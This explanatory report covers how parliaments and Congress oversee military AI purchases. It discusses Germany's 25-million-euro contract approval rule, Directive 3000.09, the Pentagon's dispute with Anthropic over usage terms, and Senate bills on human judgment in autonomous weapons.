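# How legislatures oversee the purchase of military AI

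## How governments buy military AI and where legislatures can intervene

Legislative oversight of military procurement is the power of a parliament or congress to examine, limit or refuse what a government buys for its armed forces. Those purchases now include artificial intelligence (AI) software that steers drones, picks out possible targets or summarises intelligence. In most democracies, the government chooses the system and signs the contract. The legislature grants the money, writes the laws that govern the purchase and can call ministers and officials to answer for it. How much the legislature can influence a purchase depends largely on when it acts. Early on, it knows little about what the money will buy, but if it waits to learn more, the government may already have chosen a system.

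### What armed forces are buying

Armed forces seldom buy AI as a separate item. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how they buy it as part of a new vehicle or aircraft, as an upgrade to older equipment, or as software that several systems share.

Guidance software is built into the weapon. Russian jamming disrupts the radio and navigation signals that a remotely piloted drone needs, and Ukraine has responded with drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Whether a Ukrainian drone of this kind meets that definition depends on which part of the attack the software handles. It does not if the pilot picks the target and the software only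 keeps the drone on course for the last stretch.

Targeting software works at an earlier stage. It sorts through data from satellites, drones and radar and recommends what to strike, and the weapon may belong to a different unit. Britain is working towards this on a large scale. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would use AI to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from hours to minutes.

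A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks, from drafting letters to analysing intelligence. The supplier usually keeps the model and sells the customer a licence, with a contract that sets out what the customer may do with it. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) had such a contract with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and in February 2026 the two fell out over its terms. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. It also required them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could switch off a system the forces depend on, or materially change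 one without the government's approval.

### One purchase, from need to use

A purchase might begin when an army keeps losing drones to jamming and wants one that can finish its flight unaided. Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical procurement into six phases, from assessing a need to a review after delivery, and note that for software the phases often overlap and repeat. A legislature has to look beyond these phases, because the budget comes before most of them, and updates and use come after them.

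**Need.** The army describes what it cannot do, and the defence ministry decides whether to fund a solution. Legislators have little formal say at this stage, but they can hold an inquiry, in which a committee calls witnesses, collects written evidence and publishes its findings. The defence committee of Britain's House of Commons held one on military AI, heard from firms including the American defence technology suppliers Palantir and Anduril, and reported in January 2025. An inquiry's findings are not binding, but the process puts the government's reasoning on record before any money is spent.

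A legislature can also order the government by law to plan ahead. In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, the US Congress required senior Pentagon officials to form a steering committee on advanced AI and report by 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June 2026, they found no public sign of whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline.

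**Budget.** The legislature's power is clearest when the ministry asks for money, because it can grant, cut or refuse the sum. The United States uses two kinds of law for this. The NDAA, which Congress passes every year, sets defence policy and authorises programmes but does not release money. That requires an appropriation, a law that releases public money for a stated purpose. Congress can also add a spending ban, a clause that forbids the use of public money for a named purpose. Presidential plans also depend on Congress for funding. The White House memorandum called for new high-security computing centres and a test range for military and intelligence AI, both "subject to the availability of appropriations".

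**Tender.** The ministry turns the need into technical requirements and invites offers. Legislators can decide who may compete and on what terms, though they do not choose the winner. The NDAA for 2019 in effect barred the US government from using the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE. Basumallik and colleagues describe a similar ban on certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's, in the 2026 act. That act also required the Pentagon to draw up security standards for companies that develop or host AI for it, and to weigh the benefit of those standards against the delays they could cause.

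Rules on tenders apply only to purchases made through a tender. Brave1, which the Ukrainian state founded in 2023 to bring soldiers and manufacturers together, runs an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products, and military units order from it directly. When an army buys jam-resistant drones this way, parliament has no single point at which to review the purchases.

**Contract.** The ministry picks a supplier, negotiates and signs the contract, which sets out what the supplier must deliver, what it must prove about the product and who is responsible for which failures. In Britain, and for most purchases in the United States, the government signs without needing the legislature's approval. Germany's 25-million-euro rule requires the government to submit defence contracts above that sum to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, before signing.

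**Testing.** The army checks whether the drone does what the supplier promised. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also examine whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Government lawyers do this review and need not publish their conclusions. A legislature seldom has the expertise to run tests, but it can require them by law and ask for the results. In the 2026 act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to apply it to its major AI systems by January 2028. The act set no pass mark and left the Pentagon to define good performance.

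**Fielding.** Units receive the drones and permission to operate them. The government and its commanders make this decision, and a legislature can normally secure only notice of it. In the United States, for instance, senior officials review autonomous weapons under an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review. Since the 2026 act, the Pentagon has had to notify the defence committees of Congress in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver, so the waiver may already be in force when the committees learn of it.

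**Update.** A few months later, the enemy changes its jamming and the supplier sends new software. In Ukraine, this kind of advantage can disappear within months, so drones need updates to stay useful. But an update can change how the drone recognises a target, and it may not need a new contract or budget line. Parliament will then learn of it only if someone asks the right question or the law already requires the ministry to report such changes.

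After the purchase, most parliaments can draw on a national audit office, such as the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and takes requests from its committees. Auditors can establish what the drones cost and whether they met the requirements. They cannot cancel anything, so the legislature has to act on their findings, usually in the next budget.

### Budgets, contracts and the use of force

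Legislators can judge and reject a specific purchase more easily when they vote on a contract than when they vote on a yearly budget. When a parliament budgets €300 million for "uncrewed systems", for example, there may be no supplier, no firm price and no decision on how much of the flying the software will do. That budget line is also one of thousands. A member who dislikes it can try to amend it, but in the final vote has to accept or reject the whole budget, including soldiers' pay. When parliament votes on a €40 million contract for a particular drone, the price, maker and terms are already on paper, and members can reject that drone without blocking anything else.

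Rejecting the purchase at the later vote is difficult because the army has already planned around the drone, the supplier may have hired people, and starting again could take a year or more. A parliament also votes money for one year at a time, while a contract can commit the state for ten, so later members inherit payments they never approved and can escape only by paying to cancel.

Neither vote authorises use of the weapon. In Germany the Bundestag must consent to armed missions abroad, and a 2005 law requires the government's request to state the task, the area, the maximum number of troops, their capabilities and the duration. In the United States the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress has not authorised, though presidents have often disputed that limit. British governments can send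 forces into action without a parliamentary vote, although they have sometimes held one.

When parliaments vote on military missions, they rarely specify what each weapon may do. A parliament can approve a mission years before the army owns the drones it will use there, or fund a drone for one purpose and see it used for another. To restrict how a weapon works or when soldiers may use it, legislators generally have to pass a law or set conditions on funding. Mission votes give them even less control over targeting software and general-purpose models, because staff officers use these tools every day, including in peacetime, and may never need a mission vote to do so.

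### Why the civil rules on AI usually stop short of defence

Governments have begun to write general rules for AI, but these mostly do not cover military systems, so they give legislators little help in overseeing military AI purchases.

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a law that excludes military AI. *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the current wording of Article 2(3), which excludes any AI system that an army, a private company or anyone else sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The drafters gave two main reasons for the military part of the exclusion: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law already governs defence. Negotiators did not settle the clause until the last stage of their talks. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German site for constitutional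 law, national security is likely to be hard to tell apart from ordinary public security. The official text on EUR-Lex shows that the EU's 2026 amendments changed the second and seventh paragraphs of Article 2 and added a thirteenth, but left the military exclusion unchanged.

In the United States, the comparable rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) requires agencies buying AI to determine in advance whether a system will affect people's rights or safety, avoid dependence on a single vendor, and forbid suppliers to train commercial models on the government's non-public data without consent. The memo does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that an agency acquires as a component of a "national security system". In US law, the term covers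 computer systems used for intelligence work, military command or weapons, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll.

That exclusion also remains in place. OMB's December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, again left national security systems to "other policy". The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, still includes M-25-22 and shows no replacement for it.

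In both Europe and the United States, the exemption depends on how a system is used rather than on the product itself, which matters most for general-purpose models. Under the recital explaining the European exclusion, reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, a system sold to civilians falls outside the Act once somebody uses it for military purposes, even without modification. In the United States, M-25-22 covers a model that handles the Pentagon's personnel paperwork, but not the same model inside a command system.

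In the United States, the "other policy" comes mostly from the executive. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with an updated Directive 3000.09 and a classified annex. It directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its principles. Agency heads can make exceptions of up to a year, which they report to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum does not provide for any report to Congress.

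### Four positions

Civil rules mostly do not apply to military AI, so legislators have to rely on their powers over defence. There are four main views of how they should use those powers.

- Parliament should vote on each large contract before the government signs it.
- The legislature should write limits into law, so that certain systems or uses are off the table whoever is in office and whatever the contract is worth.
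- Legislators should leave the choice of systems to the government and insist on reports, independent testing and audits.
- Legislatures should interfere less, because scrutiny takes time that armed forces may not have.

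## The case for a parliamentary vote on every large contract

The argument for a vote on each large contract starts from the fact that, until the government signs, it can walk away without owing the supplier anything. After that, changing its mind becomes more expensive. Members who want to stop a purchase or get better terms therefore have the most to gain from voting just before the government signs.

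The Tornado, a combat aircraft that West Germany developed with Britain and Italy, is an example of how much a late change can cost. In January 1980, with production under way, the programme's managers in the defence ministry calculated the cost of spreading the purchase over two more years. Postponing about DM 2 billion of work would add DM 1.55 billion for keeping factories ready for longer, DM 249 million for smaller efficiency gains from slower production, and DM 860 million in price rises. *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses* (Jung, Kolbow and colleagues, 1982), the report of a parliamentary inquiry into the aircraft's finances, reprinted the calculation. The managers wanted to keep to their schedule, so they had a reason to make delay look expensive. But even if the true cost was half their total, West Germany would have paid about DM 1.3 billion more for the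 same 322 aircraft.

If parliament refuses a contract before it is signed, the purchase is still delayed and the supplier's offer may lapse. But the state pays no compensation and does not have to keep half-used factories open.

A vote can also improve contracts that parliament approves. To get approval for a €40 million drone contract, ministry officials have to explain to people outside the ministry why the army needs this drone and why they chose this supplier and price. They can also press the supplier for better terms by saying that parliament will not accept a certain price or clause. The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how a negotiator who needs the legislature's consent can hold out more credibly than one who is free to agree. This works only if the supplier believes that parliament might refuse.

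### From the ministry's draft to the vote

Germany puts this idea into practice with its 25-million-euro rule, which the Bundestag's budget committee was still applying in November 2026. Suppose the defence ministry wants to buy the €40 million drones. Its procurement officials negotiate the contract, and the ministry drafts a submission explaining the need, price and risks. The draft goes to the finance ministry, which checks that the budget contains the money and then submits the papers to the committee.

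The rapporteurs, the members each party's parliamentary group puts in charge of the defence budget, do most of the detailed work there. They read the contract, question officials and, if the answers do not satisfy them, ask for more papers or more time. Because each group has its own rapporteur, both opposition members and government supporters can examine the purchase. But many of the papers are classified. Members may have to read them in a secure room and cannot show them to an outside engineer, which makes it hard to get a second opinion on the drone's software.

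The defence committee also considers the submission, so that members who know about weapons can comment alongside those who know about budgets. Its opinion does not bind the budget committee, which decides by majority vote. The budget committee can approve the contract, approve it with a condition, refuse it, or put off the decision.

On 4 November 2026 the committee approved six submissions, according to CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026). One changed an existing contract so that new Eurofighter jets would get better radar components. Another was a framework contract for night-vision attachments for rifles and machine guns. A framework contract fixes terms and a maximum volume and lets the army place separate orders later. A third was a call-off, a single order under a framework contract, for mobile surgical units that the ministry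 had first agreed to buy from Rheinmetall in September 2025. The committee can therefore return to a purchase after the first contract, at least when the ministry submits the later changes and orders. The public does not always hear of the committee's decisions straight away. For example, members approved weapons for the Heron TP drone on the same day, but that decision did not become known at first.

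### What the Tornado had to do with it

For four decades the rule was a parliamentary custom with no basis in statute. In *Verträge mit einem Finanzvolumen von über 25 Millionen Euro* (2024), the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) traces it to a budget committee decision of 25 May 1981. The threshold was then DM 50 million, or about €25.6 million. The service also cites an agreement that the party groups' spokespeople made the same year with the government's consent. Under that agreement, the ministry had to show contracts of DM 50 million or more, with explanations, to the responsible rapporteurs. As the service describes it, the ministry had to inform a few members, but the agreement itself gave them no legal veto.

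Writers on the rule usually attribute it to the Tornado's cost crisis. The evidence comes mainly from later legal literature, cited by the research service, that names the Tornado as one reason among others. The dates are consistent with this explanation. The Bundestag's defence committee opened its inquiry into the aircraft on 18 February 1981, three months before the budget committee's decision. The budget committee was also finishing its work on that year's defence budget, and its recommendation, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung des Haushaltsausschusses* (1981), is dated 27 May. The inquiry did not report until March 1982, so its findings cannot have produced the rule, although the crisis that prompted the inquiry probably did.

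The crisis was partly a failure of bookkeeping. In 1976 the Bundestag authorised the commitments West Germany needed to make under its agreement with Britain and Italy. A joint agency of the three countries then signed contracts with industry, and Jung and colleagues found that nobody had kept a proper record of what West Germany owed under them. By the opposition's figures, the Tornado budget fell DM 512 million short in 1980, and in 1981 the programme needed DM 803 million more than the ministry had first requested. To cover part of the gap, the ministry cut other defence spending by DM 171 million in 1980 and DM 175 million in 1981. More than half of the 1981 cut came from research and development.

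This history supports a vote on each contract, though the value of the vote would depend on the figures that the ministry could supply. Members had approved the programme in 1976, but that gave them little control over the batches of aircraft that followed. If they had voted on each new contract, they could have asked what payments would fall due in which year. They might not have got a reliable answer, because the contracts left industry some freedom over the pace of production, and the ministry itself could not predict exactly when it would have to pay. The remedies that the inquiry described were mostly about the ministry's planning and record-keeping, such as monthly reports on what it owed.

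### Which contracts the ministry must submit

The rule became law in July 2022, when the Bundestag set up a special fund of €100 billion for the armed forces. The government's bill covered only contracts paid for from that fund and provided no penalty if the ministry signed one without approval. The budget committee extended the approval requirement to the ordinary defence budget and specified what would happen to a contract it had not approved.

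Section 54(3) of Germany's Federal Budget Code now covers contracts for procurement, for development and for companies to operate something for the armed forces. The budget committee must approve any such contract over €25 million that the defence ministry or one of its agencies wants to conclude. Until it does, the contract has no legal effect, so the supplier cannot enforce it even if the ministry has already signed.

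The duty depends on the price, the type of contract and the ministry responsible. It applies to software as well as ships, but a €24 million contract for drones does not need the committee's approval. As the law is worded, a much larger purchase by Germany's foreign intelligence service would not need it either, because the service answers to the Chancellery.

The main text of a contract may tell members little if the performance requirements, payment plan and delivery milestones are in annexes. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste concluded that the ministry must submit these annexes too if the contract refers to them. They found that neither the government's right to deliberate in private, nor the security of the state, nor the supplier's trade secrets would normally justify withholding papers. The committee receives a fully negotiated contract, so members are not intruding on a decision that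 ministers are still discussing. And since the committee usually meets in private, the government can protect secrets by handing over the papers under the Bundestag's secrecy rules.

The paper is advice for a member of parliament and does not bind the ministry, but its reasoning shows an advantage of a contract vote over most other forms of oversight. Under the 25-million-euro rule, members can read the contract itself instead of relying on what the ministry chooses to include in a minister's answer to their questions.

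### When a committee condition binds the government

Members often want to change a purchase without stopping it. They might accept the drones, for instance, but want a report on how well the software recognises targets before the army uses them. The budget committee can attach such a requirement to its approval, which is called a committee condition (in German, *Maßgabebeschluss*). It also uses these conditions more widely, to set out how it expects the government to spend the budget.

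Such a condition does not bind the government by itself. According to *Maßgabebeschlüsse des Haushaltsausschusses* (2023), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a committee prepares the decisions of the full Bundestag. It can give the government orders only where the full house has authorised it to, and no law contains a general authorisation for conditions. A ministry that ignores a condition therefore breaks no law, but the committee may penalise it in the next budget, because the Bundestag usually accepts the committee's changes to the government's draft.

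The Bundestag can make a condition binding by writing it into the budget law. That law gives force to a detailed budget plan, whose notes on individual items of spending bind the government. One note in the 2023 budget froze funding for a construction project until the government had reported on the tender, on progress and on whether building could begin. The government had until 31 May to report the result of the tender, and the committee would then decide whether the project should continue. Otherwise the project would receive no further money.

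The note has to contain the substance of the condition. Another note in the same budget, about the government's economic stabilisation fund, gave only the number of the committee paper that contained the condition. The research service doubted that this was enough, since the public must be able to read the budget and committee papers are not readily available. A condition on a secret weapon could be hard to make binding this way, because the members who wrote it might not want to publish it.

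The Bundestag could not solve the problem by passing a law that made every condition binding. In the research service's view, such a law would let the committee interfere in matters that the constitution reserves to the government, and would exclude most members from important decisions. German lawyers mostly accept that the full house can leave narrower decisions to the committee, such as whether to release a particular sum. The US Supreme Court, however, has barred Congress from giving its committees vetoes of that kind.

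A condition cannot excuse a ministry from its duty to spend economically either, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found in *Zur Frage der Bindung der Exekutive an die Ergebnisse von Wirtschaftlichkeitsuntersuchungen* (2025). They considered a case in which the committee wanted a state body to run a facility, while the ministry's assessment favoured a private company. The ministry would have to follow the assessment unless the Bundestag passed a law requiring it to use the state body. The same reasoning could apply if members asked for a more expensive drone because its software was easier to inspect. The ministry could still choose that drone, but the committee's request would not be enough to justify the choice. The ministry would have to treat ease of inspection as one of the aims of the purchase and weigh the benefit against the extra cost.

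Neither paper deals specifically with conditions attached to the approval of a defence contract. The committee has leverage here that it lacks elsewhere, because the contract has no effect until members approve it, but it loses that leverage once it votes yes. Members who want the drone supplier to hand over its test data therefore do best to postpone the vote until the ministry has put that requirement in the contract. If they approve the contract first and attach the demand as a condition, they have to rely on the ministry's goodwill or the next budget to get the data.

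The Tornado programme also shows why conditions need careful wording. The budget committee attached some to the programme in 1976. In January 1981 the official in charge of the aircraft used them to argue for more money that year, in a letter that Jung and colleagues reprinted. He argued that because the conditions gave priority to running the programme economically, the budget had to provide enough to keep production at the planned rate.

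### Weaker versions in the Netherlands and Italy

The Dutch and Italian parliaments also examine individual purchases before the government commits itself. The clearest difference from Germany is that the government can go ahead if members do nothing, whereas in Germany the contract does not take effect.

The Dutch defence ministry writes to the lower house about a large project when it has identified a need, again as it narrows down the options, and finally when it has chosen a product and a supplier. For many years the ministry sent the first letter for projects above €25 million and reserved the full series mainly for those above €100 million. The ministry and parliament agreed on these thresholds and can revise them without changing a law. Members can debate each letter and pass motions, but a motion does not legally bind the government. In July 2012 a majority of the lower house voted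 to end Dutch participation in the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that produced the F-35. The caretaker government did not withdraw, and in September 2013 its successor chose the aircraft.

The Dutch procedure does have an advantage in timing. Members hear of a need before the ministry has chosen a product, while they can still argue for alternatives. When the German budget committee receives a finished contract, it may have to choose between the drone on offer and no drone for another year or two.

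Italy's procedure has more legal force. A 2012 law requires the defence ministry to seek the opinion of parliamentary committees before it approves a weapons programme from its ordinary budget. The law sets no minimum price, but it exempts maintaining existing equipment and replenishing stocks. If a committee objects, the ministry can return with its reasons. The committee can then block the programme only if an absolute majority of all its members votes against it. A member's absence therefore helps the minister, whereas in Germany the minister has to win a vote. Italian committees also review programmes, which may run for years and lead to several contracts, so they may know less about prices and terms than the German committee does.

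### Why majorities rarely refuse

In a parliamentary system, the parties that support the government normally also hold a majority on the budget committee, and they rarely vote against their own ministers. If they approve whatever the ministry sends them, the vote adds paperwork but gives parliament little control over the contracts.

The committee's recent decisions fit this description. Its members approved four submissions on 14 October 2026 (CPM Defence Network, *Haushaltsausschuss billigt 4 Rüstungsvorhaben*, 2026). They approved six more, worth almost €1.5 billion, on 4 November (hartpunkt, *1,5 Milliarden Euro*, 2026) and another five, worth just over €2.5 billion, on 11 November (hartpunkt, *Haushaltsausschuss billigt fünf Rüstungsvorhaben im Wert von 2,5 Milliarden Euro*, 2026). The two November sittings, a week apart, thus released about €4 billion. The ministry's only known setback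 came on 4 November, when a seventh submission, for Spike ER2 guided missiles, was dropped from the agenda at short notice. CPM Defence Network gave no reason. Members may have objected, or the papers may not have been ready.

Three sittings are a small sample, and there appears to be no public count of refusals, withdrawals and conditions over the years. Such a count would be hard to compile because the committee usually meets behind closed doors and does not publish its minutes or the contract papers. Approvals tend to become known because a supplier receives an order, but a submission that the ministry quietly withdraws or decides not to send may leave no public trace.

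Even a full count of refusals would be hard to interpret. Refusals could be rare because the rule is working, with officials who know what the rapporteurs will accept changing contracts or holding them back before the vote. They could also be rare because members approve everything without much thought. To find out which, a researcher would have to compare the ministry's early drafts with the contracts the committee approved, and outsiders can normally see neither.

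There is some reason to think members of a governing majority will use their power. German governments are usually coalitions, and one partner can delay a purchase its voters dislike without bringing down the government. Postponing a vote also takes less courage than voting no, and it still blocks the contract until the vote is held. Germany's long dispute over armed drones came largely from such disagreements between coalition partners.

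When the coalition agrees on a weapon, the vote is more likely to improve the terms of the purchase than to prevent it. The opposition cannot block the contract, but its rapporteurs can find a weak warranty or an unrealistic delivery date and press the ministry to correct it. They have less influence when the fault is in a classified annex, because they cannot make their case in public.

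## The case for limits written into law

A vote on a contract settles only that purchase. By the next vote, the majority may have changed its mind or lost an election, and legislators never see contracts below the price threshold. If they want a lasting limit, they can put it in a statute, which applies to purchases at any price and which the ministry cannot change alone.

Without a statute, the limits on military AI come from the law of war, the ministry's own policy and the supplier's contract. The law of war requires forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it has no specific rule on how much of an attack a machine may decide. A new minister can rewrite the policy, and the ministry can negotiate the supplier's conditions out of the contract, especially if rival companies will sell without them. In the United States, both the policy and the contract terms came under pressure in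 the first half of 2026.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not require a person to steer the weapon or approve each shot. A commander could study a stretch of the front, conclude that only enemy vehicles are moving there, and launch a drone that picks its own target among them. Under the directive, that assessment and the decision to launch can be enough human judgment if the commander also takes care to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

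The directive therefore permits autonomous weapons but requires extra reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development starts. The weapon needs a second approval before units can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Basumallik and colleagues note that any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver on the grounds of urgent military need.

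Everyone in that process answers to the secretary of defence, who can also change the process. Under a 2023 law, the defence committees must receive notice of a change within 30 days, but they have no say in it. The update the White House ordered in June 2026 was due in early September, and the Pentagon must now review the directive every year. Changing a statute is much harder, because both houses have to pass a new law and need two-thirds majorities to override a presidential veto.

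A directive also binds only the department's own people. If officials ignore it, their superiors can penalize them or decide that the case deserved an exception. Superiors cannot excuse a breach of a statute in the same way, because the legislature made the law.

The directive covers weapons, so it leaves out much of what the Pentagon does with general-purpose models. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. When the Pentagon used a model to summarise intelligence or help plan an operation, some of the most specific written limits on that use were in the supplier's own terms.

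### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited customers from using Claude to design weapons or incite violence, though the company loosened its terms for national security work.

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under such a clause, the Pentagon may use the model in any way the law does not forbid, even if the supplier's own policy prohibits it.

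Reports then emerged that US forces had used Claude that month in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked the Pentagon about this, and officials began to worry that the company might try to block uses it disliked. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policy further, but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might become critical to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The disagreement was partly about future uses, since by April there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon.

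Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a supplier it considers a danger, for example because of possible spying or sabotage. Hegseth made the formal finding on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

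Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company in late August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", and calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

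The government has prevailed so far in the Washington, D.C., case, which concerns a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk while it considered the case. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence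 work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three important pro-executive rulings since 2018. As of early December, the petition still appears to be pending.

The judges in both cases are deciding how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons or bulk analysis of Americans' data. They will not decide whether the Pentagon should have those weapons or do that analysis. The Pentagon also has other suppliers. It signed a contract with OpenAI after it fell out with Anthropic, and in June its chief AI officer said in a sworn court filing that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran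 within 96 hours. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so other companies can see how much they might lose by refusing.

The government's supporters object to private limits on the principle that officials who answer to the public should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument against leaving the limits to Anthropic, whose executives nobody elected, but it is not an argument against limits set by Congress. It may even give Congress a reason to act, because the Pentagon's new contract language makes the law the main outside limit on what the department does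 with a model.

### Five bills

Senators, nearly all of them Democrats, responded with a group of bills ahead of the committee's work on the 2027 NDAA. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), an analysis from the national security law website Just Security, compares them. The bills differ mainly in how much each would regulate.

| Sponsor and bill | Approach | Notable provisions |
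|---|---|---|
| Elissa Slotkin, AI Guardrails Act | Bans three uses and adds little else | No AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, no tracking or targeting of people in the United States, no lethal force without human judgment |
| Adam Schiff, HALO Act | Makes named people responsible | An accountable commander for each attack or class of attacks; tests that include a realistic civilian presence |
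| Kirsten Gillibrand, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Supervises AI throughout its use | Human review of uncertain or unusual outputs; audit records; no AI in nuclear targeting |
| Mark Kelly, with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Sets requirements for design and training | Commanders and operators who understand the weapon and its setting; records of targeting decisions |
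| Chris Coons and Jack Reed, RAIDA Act | Certifies systems before use | Categories of system according to how much human judgment each needs |

Slotkin's bill is the easiest to explain and possibly the easiest to pass, because it would forbid a few things that most members already oppose. Its weakness is that most military AI does none of them. The bans would not cover software that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer approved nearly everything on the list. Schiff's and Gillibrand's bills would cover much more of what military AI does, but they rely on the Pentagon to run the tests and keep the records properly.

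The sponsors also disagree about exceptions. Slotkin would let the defence secretary waive the ban on lethal autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", provided the system made errors no more often than trained people doing the same job. Coons and Reed would exempt certain systems from review, including weapons under continuous human supervision that the secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress how it meant to use such a weapon, and Congress could object. Gillibrand would let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some high-risk systems if immediate disclosure could endanger national security.

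The result of an error-rate test like the one Slotkin proposes depends heavily on the conditions in which the Pentagon runs it. In early trials, Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, recognised tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In falling snow, its score dropped to 30%. A later system might beat people in clear weather but do much worse in snow, so a waiver based on its average error rate could allow its use in the conditions where it fails.

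### What the Senate committee adopted

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's AI rules largely follow the Coons–Reed bill and include substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted these rules into the basic text, so they began with support from both parties.

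The draft uses the directive's phrase "appropriate levels" of human judgment and tries to define it. The Pentagon would have to ensure, in designing and using autonomous weapons and AI for targeting, that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". That means they must understand the setting in which they use the weapon, be able to supervise and stop it, and ensure that it complies with US and international law. The Pentagon would also sort systems into two tiers by risk to life, each with a required level of human judgment. A separate clause requires regulations that keep the use of force under a clear chain of command.

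The draft also requires a means of intervention. Operators must receive enough data to follow what the system is doing, and there must be a way to end an attack and a fail-safe that returns the system to manual control. The Pentagon would train staff to question or override the system's output, or to switch the system off. These requirements could be awkward for drones that have to work under jamming, because a pilot cannot call a drone back if the enemy has cut the radio link. Pentagon lawyers might argue that a built-in time limit or a boundary on the map is enough of a fail-safe, or they might conclude that the drone needs a link it cannot always have. The outcome would matter a great deal to the companies building such drones.

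Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of target. Investigators could then check whether a drone struck a bus because its camera failed, because the software mistook the bus for a lorry, or because an officer marked the wrong area. Recording the logic may not be possible with modern AI, though. A system can store the image, the model version and the score it gave each possible target, but these records may not explain why the model gave the bus a high score.

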